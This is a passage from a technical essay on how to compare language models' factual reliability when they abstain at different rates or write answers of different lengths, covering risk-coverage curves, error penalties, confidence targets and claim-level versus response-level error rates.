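| PersonQA | o1 | 63 | 47 | o3: 22 to 59 |
| Arctic questions | Astra | 37 | 34 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0 to 37 |
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking | 95 | 55 | o3: 49 to 54 |

Only the last pair has a clear order. The larger gpt-5-thinking answered slightly less often than its predecessor, o3, but got slightly more questions right overall, so it must have been ahead on the questions it answered. The lead could be tiny because the published figures are rounded. The limits for this pair are also narrow because the models' answer rates are close.

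Given the totals, o4-mini could have got more than 22 of the 48 questions that gpt-5-thinking-mini answered right only if it got fewer than 2 of the other 52 right. If it got even 5 of the 52 right, it would have got only 19 of the 48, three fewer than its successor. Fewer than 2 out of 52 would be a very low score, even though the questions that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined were probably harder than the rest. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a small model to abstain on logic puzzles, and with moderate penalties for wrong answers it declined 60–95% of the hard puzzles but only 5–10% of the easy ones.

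The newer model was therefore probably more accurate on the questions it answered, but confirming this requires the results for each question. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the four-group table, which would not reveal any test questions.

### What counts as an abstention

Which of the four groups a response falls into depends on how the grader labels it, and benchmarks label responses differently. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) proposes scoring only abstentions and leaving out refusals. *KGHaluBench* counts refusing, deflecting the question and admitting ignorance all as abstentions, and gives each one point out of three. NewsGuard's non-responses also mix the two, including both "I do not have enough context to make a judgment" and "I cannot provide an answer to this question".

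With GPT-5, OpenAI moved from refusing risky requests outright to giving answers that stay within safe limits. On medical or security questions, a scorer that counts safety refusals as abstentions would record this change as a higher answer rate, and possibly as more errors.

Hedged answers are harder to classify. NewsGuard counts a repeated falsehood as misinformation even if the answer includes a warning. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint experiment with NewsGuard, added a category for muddled answers. NPR asked whether a response opened accurately, whether it analysed the claim accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. It classified a response as a debunk if it met all three criteria, a complete failure if it met none, and muddled if it met only one or two.

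In one case, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it. The chatbot noted six paragraphs in that it could not find official confirmation. A new model that gave more answers like this and fewer falsehoods stated without a caveat would show progress under NPR's three categories but none under NewsGuard's.

The rule for detecting an abstention can matter as much as its definition. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) coded the same 1,000 replies twice, once with a grader and once with a rule based on the first sentence. It cites the difference in coding as one reason two of its measures disagreed. On SimpleQA, 52 of every 100 responses from gpt-5-thinking-mini counted as abstentions. Suppose 10 of those 52 contained a hedged guess, and 8 of the guesses were wrong. A grader that counted hedged guesses as answers would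 put the model's error share at 34% instead of 26%.

Partly correct answers raise a similar problem. If a question asks for a city and a year and the model gives only the city, one grader may mark the answer wrong and another may give half credit. A model that starts leaving out details it is unsure of will turn wrong answers into partial ones, but its error share will fall only if the grader doesn't count partial answers as wrong. Evaluators can limit this problem by publishing separate counts of right, partly right, wrong, hedged, abstained and refused responses for both models, so that readers can regroup them.

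A final difficulty is deciding when an abstention was a mistake. Wilcox and colleagues call an abstention false whenever the question has a right answer among its options. But a model that doesn't know the answer is right to decline, and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* points out that models differ in which factual questions they can answer. Astra's 63% therefore includes both questions it was right to decline and questions it could have answered. If it had to guess on those 63 questions, it would need to get 24 of them (38%) right to match Sol's 58 right answers. Blind guessing among four options would average 25%. Only a forced-guess test would show whether Astra can reach 38%.

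### When abstaining is itself reliability

A person who asks gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstains more often, a SimpleQA question is about a third as likely to receive a false answer as someone who asks o4-mini, and OpenAI argues that errors are worse than abstentions. An analyst measuring how many false statements users receive should not adjust for the higher abstention rate. However, that higher rate is not evidence that the model knows more.

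Caution also reduces the number of right answers, and an error rate does not show this loss. Mohamadi and colleagues measured it by training a small language model on hard mathematics problems. The model earned one point for a right answer and none for abstaining, and lost a fixed number of points for a wrong answer. They started each training run from the same model and varied only the penalty.

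| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | Other responses, mainly abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | about 34% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed about five wrong answers for each right answer lost. Raising it from 1 to 10 eliminated about seven right answers for each additional wrong answer avoided. On the logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 declined every question, so it made no errors but was useless.

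By the same measure, gpt-5-thinking-mini avoided about 25 errors on SimpleQA for each right answer it gave up relative to o4-mini. On the Arctic questions, Astra avoided fewer than two for each right answer it gave up relative to Sol. These ratios isolate the effect of abstention less well than those from the training experiment, because the models may also differ in knowledge. They still suggest that abstaining was a much better trade-off on SimpleQA than on the Arctic questions.

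Whether a model should give up some right answers to avoid wrong ones depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. If one wrong answer cancels one right answer, as on AA-Omniscience, both small OpenAI models did worse on SimpleQA than a model that never answers, because fewer than half of their attempts were right (24% for o4-mini and 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini).

The value of an abstention also depends on what the user does next. A lawyer who reads "I don't know" can look up the case, and is better off than one who gets an invented citation. Someone who asks a chatbot about a hoax and gets no answer may go on believing the hoax, which is why NewsGuard counts non-responses as failures. Users may also turn to a search engine, but in NPR's experiment, the first page of search results left false claims unchallenged more often than the chatbots did. A chatbot that declined those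 questions could therefore have left some users worse informed.

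## Comparing models at the same answer rate or the same penalty for errors

An evaluator can fairly compare two models that decline different numbers of questions in two ways. One is to make both models answer the same share of a test, which removes the effect of caution from the result. The other is to leave the answer rates alone and deduct the same number of points from both models for each wrong answer. The size of that deduction determines how much caution affects the score.

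### The risk-coverage curve

To match answer rates, an evaluator needs an answer to every question, including those the model would normally decline, and a score for how confident the model is in each answer. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Sort the answers from most to least confident.
2. Keep the top 20%, as if the model had declined the rest, and calculate what share of them are wrong.
3. Do the same for the top 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, or in finer steps.
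4. Plot the error rate against the answer rate.

The plot is a risk-coverage curve, where "risk" is the error rate when answering and "coverage" is the answer rate. At 100% coverage, the risk equals the model's error rate on the whole test. As the model answers fewer questions, the risk drops if the confidence scores are informative and stays flat if they are worthless.

In 1970, C. K. Chow studied pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an input. He found that the best rule is to answer only when the probability of being right exceeds a threshold that depends on the penalty for an error. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener developed the theory of such systems, called selective classification, in 2010, and Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks in 2017.

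In the invented example below, the new model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the old one answers 50. But the old model's confidence better predicts which of its answers are right.

| Share answered | Old model: wrong answers | New model: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 of 20 (0%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| 40% | 4 of 40 (10%) | 7 of 40 (18%) |
| 60% | 16 of 60 (27%) | 14 of 60 (23%) |
| 80% | 32 of 80 (40%) | 25 of 80 (31%) |
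| 100% | 50 of 100 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

The two curves cross at an answer rate between 40% and 60%. The old model is more reliable when both models answer 40% of the questions, but the new one is more reliable when both answer 80%. A result at one answer rate is therefore weak evidence of which model is more reliable at other rates.

Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, which is the average error rate across all answer rates. In the example, the five error rates average about 25% for both models, so this measure rates them equal. The area depends on both how many answers a model knows and how well it ranks its answers by how likely they are to be right. An evaluator can separate these two abilities by reporting accuracy alongside AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The new model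 has a higher accuracy than the old one (60% versus 50%) but a lower AUROC (76% versus 88%).

### Confidence scores for models that expose no probabilities

A language model calculates a probability for each piece of text it produces, but outside evaluators often can't see these probabilities. They have three main substitutes, and each can fail.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to ask for it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes a prompt that shows a model its earlier answer and asks it to pick one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that stated confidence matches accuracy better if the model first lists several possible answers.

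Models are often overconfident. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts. GPT-4.1-mini's average stated confidence was 91%, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 points. A risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the answers, so overconfidence alone does not distort it, but tied confidence scores do. If a model calls 80% of its answers almost certain, its stated confidence can't be used to pick out the best 20%. Asking for a number may not prevent ties, since one model that could have used any number of decimal places gave only multiples of 0.1.

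An evaluator can also ask the same question repeatedly and check whether the answers agree. One version draws ten extra answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the "semantic entropy" of the groups. The entropy is zero if all ten agree, 0.69 if they split five and five, and 2.3 if all ten differ. The method takes a lot of computation, and it fails when a model has learned a popular misconception and repeats it ten times.

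The third option is to repeat the test with increasingly strict instructions about how sure the model must be before it answers. Each round gives one point on the curve. This works only if the model follows the instructions consistently. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested five confidence thresholds on 12 versions of four small open models. The models declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a stricter one on an average of 13.5% of questions.

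### A study at fixed answer rates

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, illustrate why models must be compared at the same answer rate. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%. But the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

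The study compared two ways of making a model abstain. The first is to train the model to decline questions, which gives it a fixed answer rate. The second is to leave the model unchanged and withhold any answer whose confidence score is below a cutoff. The researchers could adjust this cutoff to match the trained model's answer rate exactly. They tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of short factual questions, without web search.

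The main training method, TruthRL, gives a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. At matched answer rates, the trained models got 26.9% of their answers wrong on average, compared with 31.3% for the original models with a cutoff based on semantic entropy. One possible explanation is that training taught the models when to abstain.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by splitting the improvement in two. At a fixed answer rate, a method can reduce errors only by producing fewer wrong answers or by withholding more of them:

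wrong answers left = original wrong answers − net corrections − wrong answers withheld

The two methods were about equally good at withholding wrong answers. About 84% of the trained models' abstentions were on questions the original model had got wrong, compared with about 85% of the abstentions chosen using semantic entropy. With a cruder confidence score, the average probability of the words in the answer, the figure was only 59%. The trained models' remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

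The researchers then trained the original models for accuracy alone and added a confidence cutoff afterwards. With a small classifier based on the model's internal activity providing the confidence score, this approach had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by an average of 1.5 points. The advantage came entirely from one reasoning model, where it was about 5 points. On the other two models, the approach was slightly worse than TruthRL on average. The classifier also needs access to the model's internals and a supply of graded answers, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack.

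A lower error rate at the same answer rate therefore doesn't prove that a new model is better at identifying questions it would get wrong, since it may have learned more facts. The study covers only small models and short questions, but the arithmetic behind this point applies to any model.

For commercial models, the easiest answer rate to match is 100%, because the evaluator only has to tell both models to guess. OpenAI's 2025 figures for gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini did not come with such a test, but Kalai and colleagues reran both models on SimpleQA for their 2026 paper, where gpt-5-thinking-mini is called GPT-5-mini.

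| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

Without the instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini's error rate when answering was 22 points below o4-mini's (57% against 79%). When both had to guess, the gap was less than 2 points. The newer model was slightly more accurate when guessing, but most of the improvement in its error rate came from declining questions.

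GPT-5-mini also mostly declined questions it would have answered wrongly. When instructed to guess, it gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions, and only about 6 of those (about 10%) were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction. The figure for the extra answers assumes that the instruction did not change the answers the model would have given anyway.

### Charging both models for errors

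An evaluator who can't make the models guess, or who wants to count caution as a benefit, can use a penalty instead. Let *C* be the number of right answers per 100 questions, *W* the number of wrong ones, and λ the number of points a wrong answer costs:

score = *C* − λ*W*

With λ = 0, the score is accuracy, and with λ = 1, it is the net score that Jackson and colleagues chose for AA-Omniscience. As λ becomes very large, only the error share matters.

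Suppose a bold model gives more right answers and more wrong answers than a cautious one. Their scores are equal when *C*(bold) − λ*W*(bold) = *C*(cautious) − λ*W*(cautious), which gives the break-even penalty:

λ = [*C*(bold) − *C*(cautious)] ÷ [*W*(bold) − *W*(cautious)]

The model that abstains more often scores higher only when the penalty is above this value. On the SimpleQA totals that OpenAI published in 2025, the break-even penalty is (24 − 22) ÷ (75 − 26), or about 0.04. The newer model, which abstains more often, therefore scores higher if a wrong answer loses more than about 4% of the credit that a right answer earns.

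Answering no questions always scores zero. A model scores above zero only when λ is below *C* ÷ *W*, which is 0.85 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 0.32 for o4-mini. The newer model therefore scores higher than both o4-mini and answering nothing when the penalty is between 0.04 and 0.85. Above 0.85, answering nothing scores highest.

The comparison between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience is closer. In spring 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported an accuracy of 57% for GPT-5.5 and a net score of 26 for Opus. Opus's accuracy was about 46%, calculated from its net score and its 36% hallucination rate as (0.26 + 0.36) ÷ 1.36.

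| AA-Omniscience, spring 2026 | Right | Wrong | Beats silence while λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 2.3 |

GPT-5.5 beats Opus only when the error penalty λ is below about 0.65. The published figures are rounded, so the exact threshold could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.71. GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini disappears when λ reaches about 0.1.

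These calculations only work if the percentages have the same denominator. The website Live in the Future divided GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86% by its accuracy of 57% and concluded that the model gives 1.51 false answers for every correct one. As a share of all questions, the model answers 37% falsely and 57% correctly, which is 0.65 false answers for every correct one.

### Stating the penalty in the question

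The scores above apply a penalty that the models were not told about when they answered. The scores therefore don't measure whether a model would have answered more carefully if told that the penalty was 3.

Kalai and his co-authors proposed a remedy in the 2025 paper that OpenAI published. Each question would come with a confidence target *t*. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model's chance of being right is *q*, its expected score for answering is

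*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) The expected score from answering is then 0.2 points at 80% confidence and −0.2 at 70%. With a penalty of λ, answering is worthwhile only when confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ). GPT-5.5 therefore beats Opus only for users who would rather have an answer with a 39% chance of being right than no answer.

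Exam boards have long used such penalties, for example in the JEE, India's engineering entrance exam. The 2025 paper adds that the model should be told the penalty, and that mainstream benchmarks, including coding tests, should do this as well as specialised hallucination tests. An imperfect model can score best at every penalty only if it is told the penalty and can adjust its caution to match. Otherwise it has to use the same level of caution for all of them.

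In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time, using an equivalent rule that gives *t* points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised Grok 4's average score per question from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. GPT-5's accuracy lead over Claude Opus 4.5 shrank from 12 points (49% against 37%) to 4 points (50% against 46%) when both models were told that there was no penalty and that they should guess. The researchers used default settings and did not design the test as a controlled comparison between models.

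### Objections to confidence targets

Which model scores best can depend on the penalty for errors, and there is no obviously correct value. According to the 2025 paper, basing the penalty on real-world harm is impractical because harm depends on the question and the user, but any stated threshold, even a random one, lets evaluators grade objectively. That makes the test fair to the models, but readers still have to work out which penalty best fits their own situation. Evaluators can help by publishing results for several penalties.

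Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. A test that states one therefore measures what a model can do when told how errors are penalized, rather than how it behaves in ordinary use.

A more serious problem is that models may not follow the threshold. Kalai and colleagues' four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Wang and colleagues varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100, and abstention rates barely changed, even though at a penalty of 100 guessing improves the expected score only when confidence is above 99%.

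Wang and colleagues then applied the correct confidence threshold themselves, discarding any answer whose stated confidence fell below it. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised every model's score at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to almost zero, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The models' stated confidence therefore contained useful information that they had not used when deciding whether to answer. Even so, no model scored above zero, so declining every question would have scored at least as well.

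Wording can affect abstention much more than the threshold does. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, adding a line that told models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one point, when it should have increased it. A high abstention rate under a strict rule is therefore not evidence that a model is using the threshold to decide when to abstain. These were small open models, and the three tests also differed in their questions and wording, so it is unclear why Kalai and colleagues' models responded more to the threshold.

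Training can help a model adjust how often it answers to a stated confidence target. He, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that earlier attempts failed because the usual training method rescales the rewards within each group of sampled answers. When a group contains only right and wrong answers, with no abstentions, this rescaling removes the effect of the penalty's size. They removed part of the rescaling and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on targets from 0 to 90%. As the target increased from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy when answering rose from about 68% to 81%.

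The model met its targets on two of the three sets of mathematics problems, but on SimpleQA Verified its accuracy fell short by an average of 38 points. It got only about 5% of the SimpleQA Verified questions right when it had to guess, so it had few correct answers to select.

Developers could also game the test by training for the announced thresholds. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* illustrates the possible result with a 7-billion-parameter model trained to abstain correctly at thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested at others. The model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at the more lenient 30%. At 75% it answered 1%, but more than 90% when told to keep its replies to a few words. Evaluators can guard against this by using unannounced thresholds and wordings. They should also publish answer rates, to expose models that decline almost everything.

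### Winning at every penalty

A claim of progress is strongest when the new model wins whatever the penalty. The difference between two models' scores is

[*C*(new) − *C*(old)] − λ[*W*(new) − *W*(old)]

At λ = 0 only right answers count, and at very high values of λ wrong answers outweigh right ones. The new model therefore scores at least as high as the old one at every penalty if and only if it gives at least as many right answers and no more wrong ones. If it also improves on at least one of the two counts, it scores higher at every penalty above zero.

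OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking narrowly meets this condition against o3 on SimpleQA, with about one more right answer per 100 questions and fewer wrong ones. GPT-5-mini meets it against o4-mini when both have to guess, but not when both can abstain, because it then gives fewer right answers than o4-mini.

The condition can be relaxed slightly, because a comparison matters only at penalties where at least one model scores above zero, the score for answering nothing. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more wrong answers than Claude Opus 4.7, so it does not meet the strict condition. But Opus would overtake it only at a penalty of about 3.5, where both score below zero. Gemini was therefore the better choice at every penalty where either model scores above zero.

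If the evaluator has full risk-coverage curves, the new model's curve must be no higher than the old one's at any answer rate. The new model could then answer the same share of questions as the old one, whatever that share is, and get at least as many right. The curves in the invented example cross, so neither model is better at every answer rate. If each model answers whichever share in the table gives it the best score, the new model scores higher when the penalty is below 1, and the old one scores higher when it is above 1. A developer can still publish the break-even penalty, here 1. A quiz writer who checks every answer could then choose the new model, and a lawyer for whom one made-up case is worse than several missed ones could keep the old one.

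## Answer length and the number of claims

In a long answer, a model can leave out a doubtful detail instead of abstaining, so an evaluator has no answer rate to match across models. The closest equivalent is the number of claims, which affects most of the error rates developers publish for long answers.

### How evaluators score a long answer

An evaluator splits the answer into claims, checks each one against a source, and combines the verdicts into a rate. Sewon Min and colleagues established this method in 2023 with FActScore, which splits biographies into single facts and checks them against Wikipedia. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024 alongside a set of prompts called LongFact, checks claims using Google Search instead. As Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, SAFE also rewrites each claim to make sense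 on its own, because nobody can check "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without knowing which film. It then discards claims irrelevant to the prompt.

OpenAI used a similar procedure when it tested GPT-5 on the FActScore and LongFact prompts. Its o3 model listed the relevant claims in each answer. Other instances of o3 then searched the web and marked the claims as true, false or unsure, ten at a time.

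The step that splits a response into claims is unstable. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, scored the same responses twice and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses.

Evaluators must also choose how to combine the verdicts. Suppose one response makes 2 claims, one of them false, and another makes 18 claims, all true. Pooling the 20 claims gives a claim-level error rate of 5%, but averaging the two responses' rates (50% and 0%) gives 25%. An evaluator who averages must also decide what to do with responses that contain no claims. Amatya and colleagues tested a model that the FAITH training method had pushed towards one-word answers. On one set of prompts, its average accuracy per response was 10% when the researchers counted responses without claims as zero, and 78% when they left them out.

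### From claims to whole responses

Suppose every claim has the same chance *e* of being false, independently of the others. A response with *n* claims then contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

| Claims per response | Responses with an error, if 5% of claims are false | Responses with an error, if 2.5% of claims are false |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
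| 20 | 64% | 40% |
| 40 | 87% | 64% |

If a model halves its claim-level error rate from 5% to 2.5% but makes 40 claims per response instead of 20, about 64% of its responses still contain at least one error, assuming errors are independent.

For very long answers, the response-level rate hardly distinguishes good models from bad ones. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o's biographies averaged about 60 claims after the first sentence, and about 9% of them were unsupported. The formula predicts an error in more than 99% of such biographies. A model that made half as many errors per claim would still have an error in about 94% of them.

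In practice, errors tend to cluster. A model might write a faultless biography of a famous actor and then make several mistakes about an obscure judge. For a given claim-level error rate, clustering means that fewer responses contain an error. Suppose a model makes 20 claims per response, and 1% of its claims are false on easy prompts and 9% on hard ones. If half the prompts are hard, the claim-level rate is 5%, as in the table, but only 52% of responses contain an error, compared with 64% if errors were independent.

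Zhao and colleagues found that false claims cluster only weakly within a response. A false claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be false (a correlation of about 0.1), and the effect did not extend beyond that claim. However, they measured each claim against the average for its own response, which leaves out the difference between easy and hard prompts. Their result therefore doesn't show that the formula is accurate for a mixed set of prompts.

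Clustering can also make the two rates improve by different amounts when answer length stays the same. Suppose a new model reduces the share of false claims on easy prompts from 1% to zero. The claim-level rate falls by 10%, from 5% to 4.5%, and the response-level rate falls by 18%. If the model instead reduces the share on hard prompts from 9% to 8%, the claim-level rate still falls by 10%, but the response-level rate falls by only 4%.

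### GPT-5.5: better claims, nearly as many flawed responses

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations in which users had flagged an earlier model's errors. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI says this is because GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per response.

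The wording of the first figure is ambiguous. Read literally, it means that the share of correct claims rose by 23%, for example from 70% to 86%. Since that share cannot exceed 100%, at least 19% of GPT-5.4's claims would have been false. OpenAI more likely meant that false claims became 23% less common. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* described the same kind of test more clearly, reporting that GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's and its responses 18% less likely to contain an error.

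A modest increase in length is enough to produce both GPT-5.5 figures under this second interpretation. The starting values below are invented, and the response-level rates are calculated from the formula.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per response | 20 | 25 | +25% |
| Claim-level error rate | 5% | 3.85% | −23% |
| Response-level error rate | 64.2% | 62.5% | −3% |
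| False claims per response | 1.00 | 0.96 | −4% |
| True claims per response | 19 | 24 | +27% |

Other starting values give similar results. To match OpenAI's two figures, the new model would have to make about 26% more claims if errors were rare in the old model's responses, and about 17% more if nine in ten of those responses contained an error.

A reader of the new model's responses would see almost as many false statements as before, and five more true ones per response. That is a large improvement if the reader wanted the extra information, and almost no improvement otherwise.

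The gain at the response level can be smaller than the gain at the claim level even if answers didn't get longer. The GPT-5.4 figures, for example, could have come from two models that both made 20 claims per response. If the share of false claims fell by 33%, from 8% to 5.4%, the share of responses with an error would fall by 18%, from 81% to 67%. For this to explain GPT-5.5's 3% drop in responses with an error, about 98% of the older model's responses would need to have contained one.

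### GPT-5: a larger gain for responses than for claims

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with gpt-5-main, the share of responses with a major error fell by 44%, while the claim-level error rate fell by 26%. Both models were tested with web search on, using prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use. The first three rows below are from the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, and the last two are calculated from them.

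| | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-level error rate | 12.9% | 9.6% | 12.7% | 4.5% |
| Responses with a major error | 20.6% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 4.8% |
| Correct claims per response | 6.8 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| All claims per response | 7.8 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| False claims per response | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

Both GPT-5 models made fewer claims than their predecessors, which helped lower their response-level error rates. They also made fewer correct claims, with a drop of 13% for gpt-5-main and 6% for gpt-5-thinking.

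According to the formula, if gpt-5-main had made 7.8 claims per response, like GPT-4o, and its chance of a major error in each claim had stayed the same, about 13.7% of its responses would have contained a major error, instead of 11.6%. The improvement over GPT-4o would then have been 33% instead of 44%, so as a rough estimate, about a quarter of the response-level gain came from making fewer claims.

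The remaining 33% is still larger than the 26% fall in false claims, but the claim-level rate includes minor errors, while the response-level rate covers only major ones. Major errors may have fallen faster than minor ones, or they may have become more concentrated in a few responses.

### Measures that account for length

FActScore's published code includes a penalty for short answers. If a response contains fewer than ten facts, the code multiplies its score by exp(1 − 10/*n*), where *n* is the number of facts. A response with five facts, all true, scores 37% instead of 100%. The penalty stops a model from earning a high score with a single safe sentence, but it does not affect a comparison between a model that makes 20 claims per response and one that makes 25.

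SAFE's measure, F1@K, rewards detail up to a chosen number of true claims, *K*. For a response with *T* claims, of which *S* are supported, it combines

precision = *S* ÷ *T*

recall = *S* ÷ *K*, or 1 if *S* is greater than *K*

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is 100% minus the claim-level error rate. Recall measures whether the answer contains enough true claims, regardless of which ones. The choice of *K* can determine which model scores higher, as this invented pair of responses shows.

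| | Brief response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 15 | 34 |
| False claims | 1 | 6 |
| Claim-level error rate | 6% | 15% |
| F1@10 | 97 | 92 |
| F1@20 | 83 | 92 |
| F1@40 | 54 | 85 |

There is no standard value of *K*. Amatya and colleagues used 20 for biographies and 19 for other factual prompts, based on the median number of claims in a set of models' responses, while one training method they reproduced uses 100. They found that changing the set of models, and therefore the median, could shift F1@K by more than 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for identical responses. An evaluator comparing generations should therefore keep *K* fixed. If *K* rises as newer models write more, the older models' scores will fall even though their responses haven't changed.

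F1@K has the same loophole as SimpleQA's F-score. As long as a response has fewer than *K* true claims, the formula simplifies to 2*S* ÷ (*T* + *K*), so adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being true exceeds half the current score. At *K* = 40, adding any claim with more than a 27% chance of being true would raise the expected score of the brief response above.

Another option is to measure the number of false claims per true claim. In OpenAI's figures, this ratio fell from about 0.15 for GPT-4o to 0.11 for gpt-5-main. The ratio is easy to interpret, but it depends only on the claim-level error rate and rises with it, so the two measures always rank models in the same order.

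A model can improve either figure by padding its answers with safe statements. Among the models that answered at length, Amatya and colleagues found that 36–46% of biographies contained claims that were true but did not address the prompt. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4–7 points on biographies and by 11–15 points on the other prompts. The true drops are probably smaller, because a human check found that the automatic filter was right about only 55% of the claims it removed.

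The FAITH model illustrates the opposite problem, because its training would look successful if only precision were measured. After the filter, its biographies had a precision of 37%, compared with 28% for the same model without the training. But they averaged only 0.4 supported claims each, and the model's F1@20 was 0.04, compared with 0.33 for the untrained model.

More recent measures try to specify which facts an answer should contain. *Beyond Precision* (2026) retrieves documents about the question and extracts a list of reference facts from them. It then measures how many of the facts important to the question appear in the answer, and how many of the answer's claims the documents support. Omitting an important fact lowers coverage, and padding doesn't raise it. Because the list is the same for every model, a missing fact is visible, as an abstention is on a short-answer test.

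*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), which introduces the GAMUT benchmark, argues that even this approach is too simple, because a flat list of true-or-false checks cannot show whether an answer puts events in the right order or groups things correctly. An answer could state every step of a first-aid procedure accurately and still be dangerous because the steps are in the wrong order.

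### Asking both models for the same length

An evaluator can also control length by telling both models how much to write. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 100 to 500 words, changing nothing else in the prompt. The share of unsupported claims rose from 5.5% at 100 words to 9.5% at 500. For descriptions of other subjects, such as viruses, it rose from 1.9% to 3.1%.

The claim-level error rate therefore does not remove the effect of answer length. A developer that released the 100-word version of GPT-4o as an upgrade to the 500-word version could have announced 42% fewer errors per claim in biographies without improving the model.

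Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes. The first was that early errors lead to later ones. They put an error, such as a wrong birth date, in the opening sentence of each biography and let the model continue. About 91% of the claims in the rest of the text were supported, the same as without the error. The second was that models lose accuracy after writing a lot of text. But a 200-word passage about a person's career was about equally accurate whether it followed 100 words on another topic or more than 400.

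The third explanation, that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably, fits the results best. In biographies of about 400 words, claims were 2 to 3 points more accurate when the model covered two topics than when it covered one. A longer answer draws on more of the model's less reliable knowledge, as does answering more questions on a short-answer test.

The same-length test can therefore work like a risk-coverage curve. The evaluator requests several lengths from each model and plots the share of false claims against the number of true ones. If the new model has a lower share of false claims at every number of true claims, its advantage can't be due to brevity. Counting claims is better than counting words because one model may fit more facts into 200 words than another. The method depends on both models following the length instruction, and it does not measure how they behave when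 no length is requested.

### Adjusting a score afterwards: HealthBench

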